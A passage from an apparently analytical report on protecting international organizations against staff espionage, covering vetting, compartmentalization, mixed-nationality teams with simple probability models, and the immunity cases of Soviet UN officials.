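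Money was the only or main motive for 63 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for 37 per cent of those who began later. Over the same period, divided loyalty, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, rose from 18 to 35 per cent. Resentment at work, a wish to please someone and a desire for recognition also appear often, usually mixed with other motives. About 60 per cent of the later group volunteered. Of those who were recruited, 4 in 10 were recruited by friends or relatives rather than by an intelligence service.

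A check on finances will miss many spies. Over two thirds of the later group received no payment, so they would have had no unexplained wealth to find.

Foreign ties became more common too. Among those who began in the 1980s, 24 per cent were known to have relatives abroad and 19 per cent to have business or professional contacts there. In the later group, 46 per cent were known to have relatives abroad and 58 per cent to have such contacts. Part of the rise probably comes from how Herbig counted, because the later cases include more illegal exports and thefts of trade secrets, which often involve people who do business abroad.

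These figures also do not show how many loyal employees have the same ties. At an international organization, almost everyone has relatives or former colleagues in another country, so foreign ties can hardly distinguish a spy from a loyal colleague. Birthplace is not a much better guide. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) counted 1,485 people identified as spying on governments or private organizations in the United States from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, but 583 were native-born Americans whom a rule against the foreign-born would have missed.

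In Herbig's later group, half were 40 or older when they began to spy and only 16 per cent were under 30. Many had presumably spent years in ordinary jobs first, although not necessarily in the posts from which they spied.

Ben-Ami Kadish, a mechanical engineer, started work at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey in 1963. A check at hiring could have found that he had grown up in British Palestine and fought for Israeli independence, but it could not have detected his spying, because he only began giving documents to an Israeli official in 1979. Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, was 59 when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers, and he gave her secret defence information. He altered her name on his security forms so that she appeared to be a man.

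Ana Montes's case shows why organizations still need checks at hiring. A fellow student recruited her for Cuba in 1984, and the two travelled there in 1985 for training that included practice polygraph tests. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became the top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. A good investigation at hiring might have uncovered the secret trip, though she had used false passports.

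Under the NATO directive, a clearance can last ten years, or seven for top secret, so someone who begins spying a year after a check may not be checked again for most of a decade. The directive therefore makes the employing body responsible for monitoring its staff between checks. Managers should deal with worrying behaviour, people with access should report changes in their private lives, and security staff should look for unauthorized activity on computers and in sensitive areas. SHAPE's security staff came to suspect the Canadian intern in this way.

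An international organization can carry out continuous checks of this kind without a government's files, and copying a document leaves much the same traces whichever state receives it. These checks are therefore better able than home-state clearance to catch someone who spies for the home state. They also fit how investigators have usually caught American spies. According to Herbig, surveillance and tips made up about three fifths of the known methods of detection.

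Constant monitoring produces false alarms, and staff who feel watched may be less willing to report an approach. Monitoring works best when spying looks different from ordinary work. Kadish, an engineer with a Secret clearance, took documents home from the arsenal's classified library, where he would not have seemed out of place. His Israeli contact had asked for them by title, and they covered subjects as varied as nuclear weapons, a fighter jet and the Patriot missile.

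## Compartmentalization: limiting what one person can give away

Vetting and monitoring will miss some spies, so an organization also has to limit what any one of them can give away. Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that each person sees only the part their job requires. It depends on the need-to-know rule, which says that a clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets but does not entitle them to any particular file. Each compartment is a set of material with its own list of people who may see it.

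Some staff still have to work across compartments. A director has to choose between designs, an engineer has to check that components fit, and an archivist may hold everyone's files. A spy in one of these jobs could take almost everything.

### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's colloquium

American civilian committees had compartmentalized uranium research since 1940. When the Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, it extended the practice from the laboratories to nearly everything else, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. The Army allowed employees only the information they needed for their jobs. They worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army divided up plant blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that nobody could easily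 guess their purpose. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but misleading account of what they were making.

General Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people work better, because they would "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, notes that Groves regarded the scientists' work as only one of many critical components of the project. To someone with that view, a physicist's curiosity about the other components was a distraction as well as a security risk.

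Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, accepted tight controls around it but wanted people inside to talk freely. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules he had set by June 1943. People could read secret papers if doing so would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The second reason makes sense because people who don't know which facts are sensitive may mention them by accident. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, and the laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its technical work.

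Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much discussion of the whole project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and engineering details from Oak Ridge and the Chicago plutonium laboratory, although Los Alamos needed this information.

Exchanges between laboratories were much more restricted. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos would share only data that helped the work at both. Their agreement named the people who could exchange information and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago.

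A better argument for openness than morale was that nobody had built an atomic bomb before, so nobody could say in advance which results its designers would need. In May 1943 a committee that Groves himself had appointed found that Los Alamos had learned about uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, somewhat by accident. The committee recommended more systematic contact with the other laboratories.

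Openness also carried a risk. Fuchs, a theorist, could attend the colloquium, but Greenglass, a machinist, could not, which is probably one reason Greenglass had less to pass on. Closing the colloquium might not have stopped Fuchs, though, because his calculations required a broad knowledge of the design anyway. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the security force listened to telephone calls and read letters but caught no spy at Los Alamos.

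The people at the centre are also the hardest to reject. In June 1943 an Army investigator concluded that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party", and suggested replacing him as one option. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves was probably right about him, but he could have rejected a machinist under similar suspicion much more easily.

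### What scientists said secrecy cost

Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told a congressional committee after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said the relevant facts were in different compartments, so scientists failed to realize that they could produce enough of the lighter type of uranium for bombs. If he was right, most of this delay probably occurred under the civilian committees, since the project was already planning large production plants when Groves took charge in September 1942.

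Edward Condon, another physicist, decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful at his old company. He compared the policy to doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton was more moderate. In December 1942 he suggested that more responsible people should be free to see across compartments.

These were the opinions of people who disliked the rules, and the delay cannot be measured because there is no version of the project without the rules to compare. The physicist James Franck may have given the fairest judgement. In September 1945 he conceded that the Army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said it had wasted talent and "precious time".

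British officials and scientists who visited in late 1942 were surprised that Groves planned still more restrictions, because many of them thought the existing ones already made efficient work impossible. They soon found that the Americans were also using compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from them, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. The two governments took many months to negotiate a settlement.

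In a joint project, whoever decides what others need to know can use that power to gain an advantage over a partner. One partner's compartments may also protect little if another partner shares information more freely. Fuchs, for example, had already gained a broad view of the work in Britain.

### The chance that an informant has everything

To illustrate what compartments can achieve, suppose an organization has 200 staff, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being an informant. These numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real organization.

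The chance that a particular person is not an informant is 0.995, so the chance that none of the 200 is an informant is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one informant is therefore about 63 per cent. If everyone can see everything, this is also the chance that an informant has access to everything.

Now suppose that only ten people have full access, and the other 190 work in ten compartments of 19 people each. The chance that at least one of the ten with full access is an informant is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5 per cent. Each compartment is open to 29 people, its own 19 and the central ten, so the chance that an informant can see it is 1 − 0.995^29, or about 14 per cent.

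| Chance that | Everyone sees everything | Ten people see everything, the rest see one compartment |
|---|---|---|
| The staff include an informant | 63% | 63% |
| An informant can see everything | 63% | 5% |
| An informant can see a particular compartment | 63% | 14% |

The organization is just as likely to have an informant with compartments as without them, but with them it would probably lose much less to one.

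The figure of 5 per cent is too optimistic if informants seek the central posts, as a competent intelligence service would want them to. If each of the ten central people had a 5 per cent chance of being an informant, the chance that at least one of them was an informant would be about 40 per cent. An organization should therefore vet and monitor these people most closely, even though they may be the hardest to replace.

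Staff turnover makes the problem worse. If each central post changes hands twice, 30 people will have had full access, and the chance that at least one was an informant rises to 14 per cent even at the original rate. A government can therefore increase the risk by rotating its nationals through such a post, even if only one of them holds it at a time.

The calculation also assumes that informants are independent of one another. A government with one informant in each compartment could assemble all the information without an informant at the centre. Colleagues in the same team could also collude, which is one reason to mix nationalities.

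Information also leaks out of compartments. Night patrols at Los Alamos collected about thirty unsecured documents a week, and Szilard thought important matters gradually got through anyway. Some people can infer what they have not seen, as Fuchs could. The model also gives every compartment the same value, although one may contain the only secret a government badly wants.

### How inspection bodies protect states' secrets

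An inspection body has to protect states' secrets from its own inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors from many countries into military sites and chemical plants. Its member states agreed on the main confidentiality rules in a treaty text, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*.

The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state's territory. Notice of an inspector's proposed appointment meets this requirement, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the state refuse the inspector in writing during that period. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard inspection agreement also requires a state's consent to each inspector. A state can use this right to keep out someone it suspects of working for a rival's intelligence service, or to keep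 out the inspector most likely to find something.

During an inspection, the state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. The state can keep some photographs and plans locked up at the site, where inspectors can use them without taking them to The Hague. The OPCW's policy on confidentiality (2018) counts even inspectors' clothes as possible sources of information.

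Afterwards, the inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to whether the state is complying with the treaty. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, thinks its release could cause damage. The OPCW classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Each employee's job description sets out what confidential information the job requires, and staff may share such information only with colleagues who need to know it.

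The OPCW can release information about a state with that state's express consent. Without it, the OPCW can publish only general information, in line with its governing bodies' decisions, and must follow approved procedures to release anything classified. Member states still routinely receive the data they need to be sure others are complying. The policy forbids states from using confidentiality to hide violations.

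The Director-General must investigate when there are sufficient signs of a breach or when a member state alleges one. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. If a dispute over a breach involves both a state and the organization, a special commission considers it.

These rules limit what inspectors can copy and publish, but, as at UNSCOM, they cannot stop a government from asking its nationals what they remember.

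### The Douma leak

In April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. The final report of the OPCW's fact-finding mission, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later, an internal document that challenged part of the case appeared on the website of a group of academics and activists.

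The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how two inspectors, whom it calls A and B, handled secret material. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), an article on a website critical of the two men, names them as Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan.

Henderson had helped the mission in Syria but was not a member of it. He wanted an engineering study of two gas cylinders found at the scene. The mission's leader told him not to contact outsiders, but in August 2018 he engaged university professors and told them they were working for the OPCW. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but it contained Highly Protected files. He then used their work to write an assessment, which he showed to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. In it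 he concluded that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air.

Whelan had worked on the mission's interim report and left in August 2018. The OPCW found that he kept approaching staff to discuss Highly Protected information.

Outside investigators interviewed 29 people. Henderson refused to take part, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW rejected. In February 2020 the OPCW announced that both men had committed serious breaches, but said it had too little evidence to show that either had sent the document to the website. It introduced compulsory training and began to review its rules.

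Whelan (2026) gives a different account. He says he wrote to the Director-General in March 2019 because the final report had left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who he says had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He received a reply in June reminding him of his secrecy agreement. He also quotes an internal message telling two staff members that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". After the investigation, the OPCW barred him for life from working there.

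Whelan appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal awarded him €20,000 after finding that the OPCW had not followed due process, according to Al-Bab. He had originally sought €350,000. The ruling concerned the disciplinary procedure and did not decide what had happened in Douma.

The OPCW has the stronger case on Douma itself. A later OPCW investigation, published in 2023, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack. Henderson had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the independent experts' work on the cylinders. But the OPCW could not easily correct him in private, because that would have meant showing him evidence he did not need for his job.

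Secrecy also made it hard for the OPCW to answer the dissenters in public. To protect the experts it consulted from interference, the OPCW did not name them, so outsiders had to take much of their work on trust. Al-Bab, which rejects the claim that rebels staged the attack, acknowledges that this left the OPCW open to criticism.

### Errors and misconduct behind the walls

The Douma affair was a leak, and nobody has shown that either man was spying for a government. But it shows how an insider can take advantage of compartments. In September 2018 Henderson obtained written permission to work with the university from a senior official who did not know that the mission's leader had told Henderson to stop. In a more open office, the official might have heard about the order.

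Managers can hide information in the same way. UNSCOM, for example, could not check whether the United States was passing on everything relevant from its eavesdropping in Iraq.

Groves applied need-to-know to Congress, which was supposed to control the money. By early 1944 officials expected the project to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, so they told a few congressional leaders about it, who kept it secret from almost everyone else in Congress. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a congressman who had heard rumours of waste, asked for more information before he approved the funds. Officials and a colleague persuaded him not to object in the House, in return for a promise that he could visit some sites. He inspected the Tennessee plants in May, a few months before the project finished its first bombs.

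An organization can reduce this danger by giving auditors access to every compartment, but each auditor is another person who could leak everything. In the example above, adding ten auditors would roughly double the chance that an informant had full access, from 5 to 10 per cent.

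## Mixed-nationality teams: what they prevent and what they do not

A mixed team is a working group with members from different states, so that no state controls it alone. How well it protects against a wrongful act depends on how many people the act requires.

Mixing nationalities on a team does little to protect secrets, because anyone who knows a secret, such as the design of a centrifuge, can give it away alone. But it can make it much harder for one state to use the team covertly for its own ends, because some acts need several members to cooperate. If three inspectors must sign a report, any one of them can prevent its falsification by refusing to sign.

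### Three signatures on a false report

Suppose a report needs three signatures. Each state has a 2 per cent chance of ordering its nationals to falsify it, and each inspector who receives such an order has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. Like the earlier numbers for compartments, these are assumptions, not estimates.

If all three inspectors come from one state, the chance that the state gives the order and all three obey is 0.02 × 0.8³, or about 1 per cent.

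If the three inspectors come from different states that decide independently, each takes part only if their own state gives the order (a 2 per cent chance) and they obey it (an 80 per cent chance). The chance that any one inspector takes part is therefore 1.6 per cent, and the chance that all three do is 0.016³, or about 4 in a million.

If two of the three states always act together, one decision covers two inspectors. The chance becomes (0.02 × 0.8²) × (0.02 × 0.8), or about 2 in 10,000. That is 50 times the risk with three independent states, but a fiftieth of the risk with one.

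The same assumptions give a very different result if the order is to copy a secret file, because then one obedient inspector is enough.

| Team of three | Chance of a false report | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| All from one state | 1 in 100 | 2.0% |
| Two states that act together and one that does not | 2 in 10,000 | 3.5% |
| Three independent states | 4 in a million | 4.7% |

The mixed team is more than twice as likely to leak, because three governments have someone on it instead of one.

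The figure of 4 in a million comes from multiplying three small chances, which is correct only if an order from one state makes an order from the others no more likely. Suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that all three governments will want the same false report, perhaps because an honest one could start a war. This adds 0.001 × 0.8³, or about 5 in 10,000, which is more than 100 times the original risk. An organization should therefore worry more about which governments might want the same thing than about how many nationalities a team has.

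People from different countries can also share a loyalty unrelated to their nationalities, as Fuchs and Hall did at Los Alamos.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The American armed forces use similar reasoning to guard against a person acting alone. The US Air Force instruction *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorized people to be present for any task in certain areas around nuclear weapons. Units must report a violation if anyone had an opportunity to tamper with a weapon while alone, even if no tampering occurred. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the two launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both.

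This rule is meant to stop a lone person who is careless, disturbed or working for someone else. It does not guard against an order from the US government, because two Americans can satisfy it. At some allied bases, foreign nationals may be part of the team if their country has an equivalent reliability programme. A mixed team might also make it harder for either government to tamper with a weapon unnoticed, although the instruction does not give that as a reason.

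The US Air Force also requires both people on a team to know the safety requirements of the task, be able to recognize a wrong act promptly, and step in to stop it. A mixed team would need to meet the same conditions, because a second person who cannot follow what the first is doing provides no real check.

A Department of Defense directive also bars people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how someone might set off a weapon without authority, from two-person teams that could reach one. This keeps people with that knowledge away from the weapons. But the two-person rule cannot protect a secret that both people have learned, because neither can control what the other says at home.

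### A warship with seven nationalities

In the 1960s NATO considered, but never built, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that its members would own, control and crew together. Priest's *In Common Cause* reports that men from seven countries tested the idea by serving on an American destroyer, the USS Claude V. Ricketts, for 18 months from mid-1964.

The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success* reports a policy that no country should supply more than 40 per cent of any department, and says that the whole crew used English. The demonstration helped to show that a mixed crew could run a modern warship. It was a much weaker test of whether such a crew could stop one state from taking control, because the captain and second-in-command were both American.

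Mixing nationalities across an organization does not guard against spying in work that one state's nationals do alone. UNSCOM's inspection teams were mixed, but American technicians installed the camera relay in which the United States reportedly hid its antennas.

### Two against two in Korea

The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea took mixing much further. The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 allowed both sides to replace worn-out weapons but not to bring in additional ones, and the commission had to check that they complied. Under US Forces Korea's *Armistice Agreement*, the UN Command, which had fought for South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not taken part in the war.

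Each side's nominees also made up half of every inspection team, and even a pair of inspectors had to include one from each side. Inspectors could submit individual reports, but these counted as "information only". Either side could therefore block the commission from issuing an accusation, whether it was false or true.

Sweden's delegate told the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 738th Meeting* (1954) that the commission could not decide anything if two members opposed the other two. It had permanent teams at five ports of entry on each side, but had to vote before it could send a mobile team anywhere else. The votes often tied, the delegate said, so for many months nobody inspected the areas between the ports, particularly in North Korea.

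Besides the problem with voting, three of the five northern ports were inactive, and railways from China crossed the border at places where the armistice allowed no permanent team. A Swiss officer reported that the teams' work in the North bordered on farce, according to a July 1954 letter listed in Dodis' *Schweiz. Delegation in der Neutralen Kommission für die Überwachung des Waffenstillstandes*, a catalogue of Swiss diplomatic documents.

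The commission did not keep secrets well either. In June 1954 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) relayed the UN commander's complaint that the Czechs and Poles were using inspections to gather detailed intelligence about his forces. The complaint is plausible because the inspectors' job was to watch military equipment arrive, though the commander wanted to abolish the commission and may have exaggerated. The armistice did not let inspectors examine secret designs, but a Polish officer could still remember how many aircraft he had seen, and a Swiss colleague could not prevent that.

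The deadlock also affected later arguments about who had broken the armistice. In a United Nations debate, one speaker objected that the commission had supplied no evidence of the North's alleged military build-up. This was a weak defence of the North because Poland and Czechoslovakia could block any such finding. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 25, 1956* (1956) records that the Swedish ambassador in Washington advised the Americans to produce tangible proof of the build-up. The American official he spoke to relied on reports from only the Swiss and Swedish members.

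### When the blocs did not vote as blocs

The four members did not always divide in the same way. In August 1955 they all rejected a South Korean ultimatum for their inspectors to leave, as Papers Past's *South Korean Ultimatum* reported. The Swiss and Swedes also angered the Americans by supporting a rule that the UN Command could replace a combat aircraft only with one of the same model and series.

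Real's *Tätigkeit der schweizerischen Delegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission in Korea, Februar-September 1956* (2023), the final report of the head of the Swiss delegation, says that the southern side had also restricted inspections until work at its ports almost stopped. The Poles and Czechs hardly ever exploited this. Real thought they wanted to preserve the commission above all else.

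The UN Command ended inspections in the South on 9 June 1956, and the commission withdrew all its teams. When Real proposed asking the armistice parties to clarify what the commission should now do, the Poles and Czechs opposed him and the Swedes did not support him. Bloc membership predicted votes on the main dispute between North and South, but it predicted votes on other questions less well.

The members of the Korean commission represented their governments openly. The Swedish member, for example, followed his government's instructions to keep quiet about the suspension of inspections. An international civil servant who followed such instructions would breach the duty of independence. The Korean case is therefore better evidence about teams of national delegates than about mixed-nationality staff who work for an organization.

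A fifth member can break a tie. The armistice also created a commission for prisoners of war, made up of the same four countries and India, which chaired it. The commission could decide by majority, but Sweden and Switzerland still submitted a separate report, which appears with the main one in the United Nations' *Interim Report of the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission*. A tie-breaker makes action easier, but it also gives each side a strong reason to pressure the country with the deciding vote.

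Alignments can also change while an organization keeps the same members. After communist rule ended in Czechoslovakia and Poland, North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish delegation in 1995.

### Why a mixed team may offer less protection than it seems to

Team members who share a language can make plans in front of a colleague who does not understand it. At an early meeting of the Korean commission, the members settled on Czech, Polish, English and French, although the Poles had no French shorthand typists and the Swedes had none for Czech or Polish. The Swedish member said they would have to trust their secretaries, according to minutes published by Dodis. A common working language, like the English used on the Ricketts, makes checking easier but does not prevent private conversations.

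Some team members also have ties to more than one of the states represented on the team. The UN recognizes only one nationality for each staff member, that of the country with which the person is most closely associated. Under the UN's *Determination or change of nationality* (2025), personnel officers consider factors including birthplace, earlier residence, family, education and the person's own wishes. In *UNDT/2013/171* (2013), a UN tribunal upheld a decision to treat a staff member as German under this rule.

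Recording one official nationality per staff member is convenient for deciding who gets home leave, but a dual national's other government may still be able to pressure them. A team with three official nationalities could include two people with ties to the same state. An organization that relies on mixed teams for security should therefore count every nationality a member holds, but it should not treat a second passport as evidence of disloyalty, because that would give staff a reason to hide it.

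A nationality rule can also lower competence by leaving fewer candidates for technical jobs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the Swiss and Swedes had accepted the strict rule on replacement aircraft because they did not understand combat aviation, though the Swiss and Swedes may simply have read the armistice strictly. An inspector who lacks the necessary expertise still weakens a mixed team. If one of the three independent inspectors would sign any report, the chance of a false report rises from 4 in a million to 0.016², or about 3 in 10,000.

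A manager who can rewrite the report after the three inspectors have signed it can weaken the team even more, because the manager's government then needs only one obedient national. On the same assumptions, the chance of this is 1.6 per cent, higher than for a team of three inspectors from a single state. The manager can also decide who joins the team and which evidence its members see. Soviet intelligence officers in senior UN posts used a similar advantage to free their colleagues for spying.

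### What the UN's geographical quotas are for

The UN's geographical quotas set target ranges for how many staff each state has, not for the mix of nationalities within a team. These ranges helped Moscow keep its posts in the 1980s. At the end of 2025, 65 per cent of states were within their ranges, 12 per cent were above, 13 per cent were below and 10 per cent had nobody in the posts that the quotas cover, according to UN-Habitat (2026).

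States discuss the quotas mainly as a matter of fair representation. In UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026), the Group of 77 complained about vacant posts and the small number of applicants from unrepresented countries. The European Union wanted to recruit the most suitable candidates from a wide geographical range. The UN Charter puts efficiency, competence and integrity ahead of geography.

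The quotas cover only a small part of the staff. According to a United Nations report of October 2025, they applied to 5,127 posts at the end of 2024, when the Secretariat had 35,231 staff. The quotas exclude language posts, although translators and interpreters can see or hear a great deal of confidential business. Some of the Soviet intelligence officers, and the three Chinese reporters in the Qiu case, worked in language services.

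A state's position can also change without any change in staff. The United States was 26 people short of its range at the end of 2023 and 113 short a year later. According to the same United Nations report, the General Assembly had added posts to the system, which raised the minimum for many countries. China's shortfall grew from 171 to 258 for the same reason.

Because the ranges apply to the Secretariat as a whole, a state can stay within its range while its nationals fill every post in one sensitive unit. The policy on the Ricketts was better suited to security because it applied to each department. But a limit of 40 per cent would let two allied states together supply 80 per cent of a department.

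## Immunity, prosecution and dismissal of staff who spy

Vetting, compartments and mixed teams will not stop every spy, and when an organization or a host state catches one, its options depend partly on the spy's legal immunity. International staff need some protection because a state could otherwise arrest an official whose report it disliked. Article 105 of the UN Charter entitles officials to the immunities "necessary for the independent exercise of their functions". The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) sets out the details.

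### Who has immunity, and from what

| Person | Protection from arrest | Protection from the courts | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official | For official acts only | For official acts only | The Secretary-General |
| Assistant Secretary-General | Full, like a diplomat's | Full, like a diplomat's | The Secretary-General |
| Secretary-General | Full, like a diplomat's | Full, like a diplomat's | The Security Council |
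| Expert on mission | Full during the mission | For acts done in the course of the mission, even after it ends | The Secretary-General |

An ordinary official who photographs a naval base on a day off can be tried like anyone else, but an Assistant Secretary-General who does so can't be tried unless the Secretary-General waives the immunity. This immunity also covers the spouses and young children of these senior officials. The UN later created the rank of Under-Secretary-General, which has the same immunity, so the most senior Soviet official in New York was much safer from arrest than the Soviet translators were.

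Experts on mission have more protection from arrest than ordinary officials. If the police suspected a weapons inspector of spying, they would have to wait until the mission ended or ask for a waiver. This rule is sensible because a hostile state's police could otherwise arrest inspectors to stop them from searching its factories. The Convention also protects inspectors' papers.

Some of these protections apply against the home state too. Under the Convention, a diplomat who represents a government at the UN has no immunity from that government. The Convention makes no such exception for UN officials, so a home state may not prosecute its own nationals for their official work. Officials are also exempt from national service, which stops a government from recalling them by drafting them into the army. The United States joined the Convention only in 1970 and did not accept this exemption for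 its own citizens.

The Secretary-General has "the right and the duty" to waive an official's immunity if, in his opinion, the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Tavadian explains that the official has no say because the immunity belongs to the organization.

If an ordinary official is accused of spying, there is usually no immunity to waive, because spying is not part of the job. This leaves open who decides what the job includes. In 1999 the International Court of Justice considered the case of Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights expert whom companies in Malaysia had sued over an interview. It advised that national courts must presume the Secretary-General is right about whether an act was official, and may depart from his view only for the most compelling reasons.

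### Six Soviet officials in American courts

The FBI arrested Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet engineer who worked on the UN's buildings, in New York on 4 March 1949. It also arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee whom it accused of passing him secret information. The Soviet embassy argued that Gubitchev had diplomatic immunity because he was still a Third Secretary in the Soviet Foreign Ministry and had entered the country on a diplomatic passport and visa.

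Gubitchev refused a lawyer, so Judge Simon Rifkind raised the question of immunity himself. In *United States v. Coplon* (1949), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, he held that "unlawful espionage is not a function of the defendant" as a UN employee. A 1945 American law already limited UN staff's immunity to official acts. Secretary-General Trygve Lie had taken much the same view soon after the arrest, according to *Protest Rejected* (Papers Past).

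Gubitchev later hired a lawyer and claimed diplomatic immunity again. The same court's *United States v. Coplon* (1950) records that he had signed the UN oath in September 1946, although his ministry considered him to be "in a mission of long duration". Judge Sylvester Ryan ruled that neither his rank nor his visa made him a diplomat in the United States, since he had never done a diplomat's work there.

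A jury convicted Gubitchev in March 1950, and Judge Ryan sentenced him to 15 years. Papers Past's *Russian Official Sentenced* reported that Ryan suspended the sentence at the request of the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. Gubitchev had to drop his appeal and accept deportation. He refused at first but later agreed, according to Papers Past's *Appeal Lodged*, and Time's *Trials Day of Judgment* reported that he would leave on a Polish liner.

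Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had wanted to deport Gubitchev from the start. *Memo of Telephone Conversation*, by his aide Battle (1949), shows that Acheson expected Moscow to arrest American employees there who lacked diplomatic immunity. He also worried about appearing to railroad "the girl", Coplon, while Gubitchev went free. Coplon received a long sentence too, but she never served it, because appeals courts found fault with how the government had gathered and used its evidence.

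Igor Melekh ran the Russian language section of the UN's conference services. An Illinois grand jury charged him in October 1960 with conspiring to collect maps, photographs and other information about military sites. His lawyers argued that Article 105 gave him an ambassador's immunity.

In *United States v. Melekh* (1960), Judge William Herlands in New York rejected Melekh's claim to immunity based on how Article 105 of the UN Charter was drafted. The League of Nations Covenant had given League officials "diplomatic privileges and immunities" while they were on League business. The committee that drafted Article 105 deliberately avoided the word "diplomatic" and granted officials only the immunities they needed for their work. Herlands added that if Melekh were right, any government could create immunity in the United States by calling someone a diplomat and sending him to work at the UN.

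The ruling should have led to a trial in Chicago, but Attorney General Robert Kennedy asked the judge there to drop the charges if Melekh left the country by 17 April 1961. The judge reluctantly agreed, and then also released Melekh's co-defendant. Time's *Espionage One That Got Away* reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk hoped this would help protect Americans in the Soviet Union. The magazine suspected a secret deal.

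Ivan Egorov worked in the UN's personnel office, to which the KGB particularly wanted access. In July 1963 a grand jury charged him and his wife, Aleksandra, with conspiring with Soviet military intelligence to obtain defence secrets. His claim to immunity also relied on a diplomatic passport, which described him as a First Secretary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected the claim on 7 October in *United States v. Egorov* (1963).

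Four days later, the United States exchanged the couple for two Americans, according to RFE/RL's *Prisoner Swaps Between Washington And Moscow (And Other Countries)*. The Soviet authorities had arrested one of them, the student Marvin Makinen, in Kiev in 1961. They had arrested the other, the Jesuit missionary Walter Ciszek, in 1941, according to Fox News' *Notable past spy swaps involving the United States*.

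An American naval officer working with the FBI and Navy investigators posed as a seller of secrets to Valdik Enger, a UN political affairs officer, and Rudolf Chernyayev, who worked in personnel. On 20 May 1978 agents arrested Enger and Chernyayev at a drop site in New Jersey, along with Vladimir Zinyakin of the Soviet mission to the UN. Zinyakin had diplomatic immunity, so the United States could only expel him, according to *Espionage* (1989), a publication by NISCOM, the Navy's investigative service.

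The Soviet ambassador claimed the same immunity for Enger and Chernyayev. In *United States v. Enger* (1978), Judge Frederick Lacey of the federal district court in New Jersey observed that nobody had explained why their UN work required them to be in New Jersey, and he let the case go ahead. A jury convicted both men, and each received a 50-year sentence. In April 1979 the United States sent them home in exchange for five Soviet prisoners, including the dissident Aleksandr Ginzburg.

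According to *Four Steps for Halting U.N.-Based Spying Against the United States* (Geran, 1986), Gennadi Zakharov worked at the UN's Centre for Science and Technology for Development. The FBI arrested him on 23 August 1986. He had no diplomatic immunity, and the earlier rulings gave him little basis for claiming it. A week later, Soviet officers arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow. Daniloff flew home after a month of negotiations. The next day, Zakharov pleaded no contest and received probation on condition that he leave the country within 24 hours. President Reagan denied that this was a trade, though the timing makes his denial hard to believe.

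| Official | Sentence | Time from arrest to departure | People the Soviet Union released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubitchev | 15 years, suspended | About a year | None announced |
| Melekh | None, charges dropped | Less than six months | None announced |
| Egorov | None, exchanged before a verdict | About three months | Two Americans |
| Enger and Chernyayev | 50 years each | 11 months | Five Soviet prisoners |
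| Zakharov | Probation | About five weeks | Daniloff and the dissident Yuri Orlov |

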